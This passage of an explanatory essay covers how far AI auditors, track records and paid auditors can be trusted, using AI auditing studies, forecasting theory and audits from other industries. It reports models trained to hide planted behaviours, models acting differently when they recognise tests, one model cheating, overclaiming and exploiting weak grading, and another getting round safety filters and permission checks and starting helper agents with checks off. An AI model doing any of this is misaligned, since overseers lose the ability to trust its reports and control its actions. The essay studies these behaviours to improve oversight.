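An AI reviewer could look for faults that nobody had thought to test for. According to the survey of auditing tools in *ANCHOR* (2026), Anthropic used agents to search Claude Opus 4 for deception and hidden goals before releasing it. In Petri, another tool, an auditor model invents scenarios, holds long conversations with the model under test and simulates the results when that model tries to use software. *ANCHOR* also notes that some auditor models refuse to play a malicious user, which makes the model under test look safer than it is.

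In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI auditor could identify a model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

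With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best of 13 sets of tools raised its success rate to 58.0%. In that set, a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. These tools raised success to 87% on some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and were then trained hardest not to confess. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best prompting tools, and one meant to make models more honest cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

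Suppose an assessor certified every system in which the best version of this agent found no fault. The agent would miss 42% of faulty systems, so even with no false alarms the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.42, or about 2.4. A certificate would raise confidence from 80% to about 90%, compared with 97% for the assessor in the first worked example. False alarms would make the certificate less informative, but the study could not measure their rate because all 56 models had a planted fault. A stronger agent would probably find more faults, though stronger models might also be better at hiding them.

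Auditors also have to interpret what they find. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this kind of judgement when it tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing experiments and writing short research reports, with one attempt at each and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees.

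In a pilot experiment on other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same mistake would be serious in a safety audit, because an auditor testing a model for dangerous knowledge might report that the model lacked it when the model had only reached its output limit.

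In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with newer models, and again none of the six met Epoch's standard. Models can also be poor judges of their own research. When Epoch asked agents to discover a new training technique, their best attempts achieved 15% of the gains of a human-designed one, and Owen and Bye (2026) warn in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI "will claim otherwise".

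A model's bias toward its own work may depend on the task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models write drafts under explicit instructions. When a draft broke an instruction, a simple program confirmed that there was an error and that a proposed edit would fix it. The models showed little or no tendency to reject valid corrections just because they had written the draft. This is reassuring for tasks where a program can check the answer, but readers need an AI's opinion least on those tasks.

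### How much a panel of AI reviewers adds

If one AI reviewer is unreliable, a company could hire ten. How much that helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between reviewers' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always err together. For n reviewers, the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative is:

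effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging. The average of n equally reliable, independent opinions has 1/n of the variance of a single opinion. If every pair has correlation ρ, the average has (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of a single opinion's variance. The effective number is the number of independent opinions whose average would have the same variance.

Ten reviews with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent reviews. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7 here. In the earlier example, each certificate multiplied the odds that a system was safe by 9. Ten independent certificates would multiply them by about 3.5 billion. If we use the formula as a rough guide, ten with a correlation of 0.6 would multiply them by only about 31.

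AI models share errors, and may share more as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. It warns that people will defer to AI reviewers as errors become harder to spot, while those reviewers increasingly miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

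*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Human annotators shared fewer errors on these questions and were equivalent to about 5.8 independent judges.

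Some of these "errors" may be debatable, since people disagreed about many of the sentences and the models may have shared a reasonable minority reading. But other tasks produce similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges counted as about 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to label products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as about 2.6. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so using more than one reviewer can help, though twenty may be more than is useful.

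Using AI reviewers from different developers helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two reviewers from one family count as 1.3 independent opinions, and two from different families count as 1.5. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, on one measure of error across 15 open models. None of these experiments involved a full safety audit, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Human experts share errors too, which limits what their agreement can prove.

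### When the reviewer's maker is under review

Anthropic used its own AI agents to help test its model Claude Opus 4. An outsider reading the results of such a review has to trust the company about both the product and the reviewer, because the company chooses the reviewing model, writes its instructions and controls its training. It could weaken the review without faking anything, for example by choosing a model that rarely challenges vague answers. Even an honest company's review can miss problems, because models from one developer share more blind spots than models from different developers do.

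A model that does well on other work may not be a good safety reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra, which tied for the lead in Epoch's October tests, underperforms on safety research tasks.

A company could use a competitor's model to review its AI system instead of its own model. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the competitor might gain from a harsh review, and the two models would still share many errors. The companies would also have to agree on who could see the evidence.

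A better option is for an outside body to test the reviewer. It could plant faults in some models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, leave others unchanged, and publish how often the reviewer missed a fault or raised a false alarm. Attestation could then show that the company used the tested version. The outside body would need to keep its test models secret. Faults that arise naturally may also be harder to find than planted ones. Relying parties would still have to trust the outside body, which would be one of Goldman's "meta-experts".

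Sometimes it hardly matters who made the reviewer. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche and the proof that it is reliable. Con-leche then helped confirm a Riemann proof that Claude had helped find. The confirmation didn't rest only on Claude's work, because Lean's official kernel had checked the proof about con-leche, and checkers written by third parties also accepted the Riemann proof.

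An AI auditor that finds a fault can offer something similar by handing over the conversation in which the model misbehaved. Anyone with access to the model can then try to reproduce it. Debate, in which two models try to expose each other's mistakes, is meant to reveal more faults in this way. But an auditor that finds nothing has no such evidence, so readers of its report need to know how thoroughly it looked and how often it has missed faults before.

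## Track record as a source of credibility

A certificate can draw on the system's past behaviour and the assessor's past judgements. A chatbot may have answered a million questions without helping anybody build a weapon, even though nobody competent ever assessed it. An assessor may have an excellent record on systems unlike the next one. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a layperson can get. It also seems to remain useful when expert analysis is easy to produce, since a language model can improve a report but can't change past results. How much either record proves depends on how many real chances to fail it contains.

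### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model mishandles a certain kind of request with probability p, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. An assessor who has seen n clean trials can reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

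e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. Automated tests can run that many short conversations quickly, so the number of trials is not much of an obstacle for modest targets. But a chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could fail a hundred times a day if it receives a million such requests.

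Testing alone is an impractical way to establish a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a common requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They calculated that somebody with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After a thousand failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of surviving a thousand more and about a 9% chance of surviving ten thousand more. For an even chance of a billion more, testers would first need to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

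The requirement still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, so it is not excessive.

Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less, because testers first meet the faults that cause failures most often. Littlewood and Strigini report that in a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

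Confidence in very high reliability must therefore come mostly from what people believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such beliefs, including the developer's success with earlier products. If a development method has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, that probability is 6/7, or about 86%.

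Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this type of argument, claiming that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in its newer ones. "Misalignment" here means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, the argument assumes that models trained in similar ways behave similarly. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and Anthropic concedes that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic also bases its conclusion on its training processes and direct tests for misalignment.

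### Why an update restarts the count

A fix can make a program's good track record a poor guide to its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be running the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

AI models are usually replaced before they can build a long track record. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026) and had released Fable 5.1 by the start of September. It replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so Fable 5.1 had about ten weeks to build a record.

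Successive versions usually have a lot in common, so discarding the old record entirely would be too strict. An assessor might count each old trial as a tenth of a new one, which would make 30,000 clean trials of the previous version worth 3,000. The upper limit for the new version would then start at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. But nobody knows whether a tenth is the right weight, and it could differ between behaviours. In peralice's tentative experiment, telling the models they were in a benchmark barely affected Fable 5.1's cheating but greatly reduced Fable 5.2's.

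### When the model recognises the test

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini required the same of tests on aircraft software, but an autopilot does not detect that it is being tested. An AI system with evaluation awareness can recognize a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use, even when the assessor has chosen realistic requests.

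In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. To find the unspoken kind, an investigator goes through each transcript of an automated audit with tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect its choices. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

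If Mythos 5.2 recognised a random 43% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, the evidence would be only modestly weaker. Of 30,000 clean trials, about 17,000 would be useful, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,700. But contrived temptations, the tests most likely to expose a fault, are probably easier for a model to recognise than dull requests. If it recognised all of them, no number of clean trials would show how it behaves when it takes a temptation to be real.

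Some of peralice's other results fit this worry. On tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, while Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with accidental loopholes in its grading. peralice suspects that when a task doesn't look like a trap, Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

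Records of real use avoid part of the problem, because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes monitoring of the model's work inside the company. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases it started helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases were less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. But the figure includes only what the monitors caught, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at carrying out side tasks without being detected. An outside assessor would also need access to the logs.

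### How to pass a test without knowing anything

An assessor's record should be easier to interpret, since readers can compare past judgements with what happened. A common check is calibration. If an assessor gives each of many systems a 10% chance of a serious incident, about 10% of them should have one. But an assessor who knows that a tenth of all systems have incidents can say "10%" every time and be perfectly calibrated. Those forecasts would be the same for safe and unsafe systems, so they would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and wouldn't help anyone tell the two apart.

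Ignorant forecasters don't even need to know the overall rate. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that such forecasters can become calibrated in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random, with odds that depend on their record so far. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when a forecaster said "40%" and on less than 50% of the days when the forecaster said "50%". The forecaster now picks one of the two numbers at random. Rain makes the record worse if the pick was 40% and better if it was 50%, and a dry day does the opposite. With the right odds for each number, these changes cancel on average whatever the weather does.

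Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to a very broad class of tests. The class includes every test that ends by a fixed date, judges a forecaster only by forecasts and outcomes, and almost always passes someone who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are. A forecaster who doesn't know those probabilities can almost always pass such a test too.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster moved second and knew nature's probabilities, they could report them and pass, because the test passes anyone who reports the true probabilities. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that moving first is no disadvantage in such a game when both sides can randomise, so the forecaster also has a random strategy that passes without knowing nature's choice. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* lists nine papers with similar results, including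 those by Foster and Vohra and by Sandroni.

These theorems do not show that assessors with good records are bluffing. A bluffer has to know the test in advance and tailor forecasts to it, which many real assessors cannot do. The results also depend on requiring the test to pass truthful experts whatever the truth is. Stewart shows that testing a single expert can work if the tester accepts a risk of failing a real expert that is small according to the tester's own prior beliefs.

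Another solution is to restrict the theories an expert may hold. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010), Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues consider only theories that an expert can learn from data, as with most standard statistical models. The expert names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a precise prediction about future frequencies. An informed expert passes the test, and an uninformed one can't manipulate it. An AI assessor could similarly promise to monitor a model for three months and then predict how often the model will bypass its permission checks in the next three.

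### Comparing assessors with one another

*On comparison of expert* (2017) points out that a relying party who rejects one expert still has to rely on something, perhaps another expert or their own intuition. It may therefore make more sense to ask which of two forecasters is better informed, which is much easier to answer than whether one is good enough.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. The tester needs no knowledge of the subject and can reach any desired confidence in a fixed time. A natural way to compare the experts is to multiply the probabilities each gave to the outcomes that happened and favour the one with the higher product.

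Suppose a well-calibrated expert gives 90% to one answer on each of ten yes-or-no questions, while a bluffer always says 50%. The expert will typically be right on nine. We can compare the two by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the correct answers. Each question the expert gets right multiplies this ratio by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the one miss multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. After ten questions the ratio is 1.8^9 × 0.2, or about 40 to 1 in the expert's favor.

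Random guessing is unlikely to put a bluffer far ahead of an informed expert. If the expert gives an outcome its true probability p and the bluffer gives it q, the bluffer's score relative to the expert's is multiplied by q/p when that outcome occurs. The average of q/p, weighted by the true probabilities, is the sum of the bluffer's probabilities, which is 1. The relative score starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average, so the bluffer's chance of getting 20 times ahead is at most 1 in 20.

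The main condition is that one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities. If neither does, the comparison may just pick the less ignorant one. The two must also disagree often enough for the outcomes to show which is better, although a relying party loses little by choosing the wrong one when their forecasts are nearly the same. For cases with no true expert, Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, found a test that several bluffers cannot all manipulate at once, but it fails some true experts.

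The track records of AI assessors are hard to compare because assessors seldom make numerical forecasts on the same questions, such as the probability that outsiders will publish a way around a model's biology filters within 90 days. Risk reports tend to use words instead. Anthropic's first one, in February 2026, rated a risk as very low. The company later found that it had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, on platforms the report had not considered, and changed the February rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without a number, nobody can calculate how wrong "very low" was. Anthropic also found and published the mistake itself, so counting it against the company would give others a reason not to look for their own mistakes.

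### Building a good name and spending it

An assessor with a good record may still become lax, depending on what its reputation is worth and what it could earn by being less careful. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models this for credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay and are normally paid by those borrowers.

In a model by Mathis and colleagues, investors don't know whether a rating agency is committed to honesty or opportunistic. Sound ratings gradually earn their trust, and the failure of a highly rated product destroys it. An opportunistic agency rates carefully while its reputation is weak, then starts approving doubtful products once its reputation is strong enough to sell them. Reputation keeps such an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products, because it risks losing that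 income whenever it approves a doubtful one.

For example, suppose a developer offers an assessor a fee of 6 for a doubtful certificate. The assessor has a one in five chance of being exposed, in which case it would lose all its other work. If that work is worth 20, the expected loss is 4 and the assessor gains by signing. If it is worth 60, the expected loss is 12 and the assessor refuses. By this logic, a large accounting firm that certifies AI systems as a sideline has more reason to be careful than a specialist that depends on fees from a few AI developers.

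Economists disagree about how far reputation can be trusted. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* presents a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, and distortion arises because buyers can choose not to reveal the ratings they buy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* argues that the value of a good reputation changes with fees, the chance of default and competition for analysts. Its model predicts less accurate ratings in booms, when fees are high, failures are rare and good analysts have better offers elsewhere, and AI certification is starting in such a boom.

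When expert analysis takes little effort to produce, an assessor can more easily exploit its good reputation. It can stop doing careful work and keep publishing reports that look just like its earlier ones. If the AI systems it certifies rarely cause harm, years may pass before anyone notices.

### How forecasts about AI have scored

Almost no AI certificates have been scored, but researchers have scored many forecasts by the kind of experts who might issue or advise on them. The largest early exercise began in 2022, when 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

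Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, including whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

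The most important result for certification comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run catastrophic risks to humanity. The most and least worried forecasters had similar records, so a layperson could not use their scores to decide whom to believe. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030.

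More recent forecasts have also lagged behind AI progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature in about 2054. In November 2026, a proof found with Claude settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

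In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' expectations of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, AI researchers did better, and the leaders of AI companies came closest. The leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Company leaders' correct predictions don't show that they are the best judges of safety. They were predicting what their own products would be able to do, which they know more about than anyone else and like to advertise. Nearly all these questions also depended on how fast AI was improving. Anyone who expected fast progress, for any reason, would have got most of them right, so the correct answers should count as far fewer independent successes.

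AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar result from another contest in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human scores in that contest come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it organises superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

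A program could also have scored respectably on ForecastBench without knowing much, by copying market prices. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) reports in *the copier line* that none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price by 11 August 2026.

When forecasts take little effort to produce, misleading track records also become easier to create. Somebody could create 1,024 AI "assessors", one for each possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. One would get all ten right, and the owner could advertise it and delete the rest. A record is convincing only if the forecasts were published before the outcomes were known and readers can see the forecasts from all of the owner's assessors.

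### Assessors with no record

A new assessor has no track record, and building one could take decades. Suppose it certifies 20 systems and none causes visible harm. If every unsafe system caused visible harm soon after certification, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 14% of its certificates were wrong. If only one unsafe system in ten did so, the 20 results would set no useful limit on that share. Showing that fewer than 10% of its certificates were wrong would then take about 300 certificates with no visible harm, more than a small specialist is likely to issue in many years.

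Relying on reputation therefore protects established firms, as Cui and colleagues feared it would among freelancers. Some protection may help, since an assessor that expects years of good business has more to lose from issuing a lax certificate. But if developers can choose only from a few established firms, a careless one may keep its clients because newer firms have no track record.

Newcomers can build a record faster on questions whose outcomes are known soon. On ForecastBench, a new entrant gets a preliminary score after about ten days and a place on the main ranking after 50 days. The planted-fault tests already suggested for AI reviewers would be more relevant to certification, with new and established assessors examining the same models. A good result would show that an assessor can find faults, but not that it will report them when the developer is paying.

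## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from other industries

In most industries, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor and can replace it the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market that worked differently. They therefore worked with a regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to create one and measured the effects.

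### How lenient auditors win clients

This arrangement can favour lenient auditors even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose 100 factories need a yearly pollution audit and 44 of them exceed the legal limit. A strict auditor and a lenient one start with 50 clients each, including 22 violators. The strict auditor reports all its violators, the lenient one reports none, and each year half of the factories the strict auditor reports switch to the lenient one. The strict auditor has 39 clients after a year, and eventually only the 28 that are within the limit.

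A strict auditor may lose clean factories as clients too, because lenient audits cost less. An auditor that has already decided to pass a factory saves money by not taking measurements. In Gujarat, plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then about $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. If the regulator treats all audit reports alike, a clean factory has no reason to pay more for a proper audit.

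Gujarat had rules meant to prevent this. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and plant owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Officials suspected some auditors, but one told the HKS Case Program (2016) that "we had no proof".

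### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to this type of audit in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random from those willing to take part, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for proper measurements and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

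Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The old system's auditors had reported dust from boiler chimneys above the limit at only 7% of plants, while the colleges found it above the limit at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor covering up for polluters would have no reason to hide very low readings, so some auditors were probably writing down a compliant number without measuring anything.

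Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked in both systems reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a real certificate, assuming auditors never reported a violation where there was none. In the old system, auditors passed about 65% of the readings that were actually over the limit, so the likelihood ratio was about 1.5 and only about two-thirds of the readings that passed were within the limit. In the new system, auditors passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, so the ratio was about 7 and about 92% of the readings that passed were within the limit.

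The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with how the regulator enforced the limit, since it seldom shut down plants that were slightly over but often acted against those that exceeded it tenfold. Part of the average reduction was due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

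### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant in the new system got all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though there are some clues. Pollution readings in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately after the colleges had re-checked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, and Duflo and colleagues call the evidence about re-checks tentative.

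They also argue that each reform would be easy to undermine if adopted alone. Auditors who earn more but face no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing better audits. Re-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency keep attracting clients. Random assignment without a regulated fee may leave the auditor too little money to do the work.

Two years may also have been too short for people to learn how to cheat the new system. Duflo and colleagues mention that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

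### What lasted after 2015

Gujarat adopted part of the package. The pollution board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since March of that year, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price. The re-checks used in the experiment did not become policy. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the study, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to re-measure. A former official said that the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions and kept the rest for later. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but made no changes.

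India's national auditor, the CAG, later looked at audit reports from 26 industrial sites for 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the board's own inspections and continuous monitors. The audit reports were also not public. The mismatches do not prove that false reporting has returned, because readings from different days can differ without any misreporting. The sites also included power stations and refineries, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. Finding out would take another round of surprise re-measurements, and the board had fewer people to organise one after the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018.

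### Supply-chain audits and who pays for them

Big brands commonly hire auditors to check conditions in the factories that supply them. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory at different times and allowed for factors such as the size of the audit team. Auditors reported an average of 5.9 violations when the factory or its agent paid, and 6.5 when the brand paid, a difference of about 8%.

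The number of violations reported depended on the audit team as well as on payment. Teams reported about 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. Teams with more training tended to report more, by about one violation for every seven extra courses taken by the best-trained member. More experienced teams also reported more, though each additional year made less difference. All-female and mixed teams reported somewhat more violations than all-male teams.

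The 8% difference looks small beside the Gujarat result, perhaps because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually could not choose a more lenient auditor. That would suggest choosing the auditor matters more than paying it. But the two studies measured different things. Short and colleagues had no independent count of violations, so both kinds of audit may have missed many. The factories that paid may also have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not capture.

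### Credit ratings when the borrower pays

Moody's and Standard & Poor's used to sell their credit ratings to investors, then switched to charging the companies that issue bonds. Moody's switched a few years earlier, which created a natural experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increases were concentrated among lower-quality bonds and bonds expected to bring larger fees, where an agency had the most to gain from a generous rating.

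Later studies found similar results. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied ratings of complex bundles of debt within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same payer, so separating judging from selling may help even when the client still pays.

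Charging investors for ratings also has weaknesses. Once a rating is public, investors can use it without paying, so the work is hard to fund. Investors who already hold a bond may also dislike seeing it downgraded. AI certificates meant for the public would be similarly hard to fund if they relied on payments from readers.

### Re-checking financial audits

American companies choose and pay their own auditors. After the scandals of the early 2000s, Congress left that arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to re-check the auditors' work. Its inspectors select audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The table gives the percentage of inspected audits in which the auditor did not have enough evidence, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection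 results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| EY | 37 | 28 | 5 |
| KPMG | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| PwC | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| BDO | 86 | 60 | 34 |
| Grant Thornton | 54 | 48 | 33 |

The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean a company's accounts are wrong. The figures also don't describe the average audit, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. All six firms are paid by the companies they audit, yet their deficiency rates range from 5% to 34%, so audit quality evidently depends on a good deal besides who pays.

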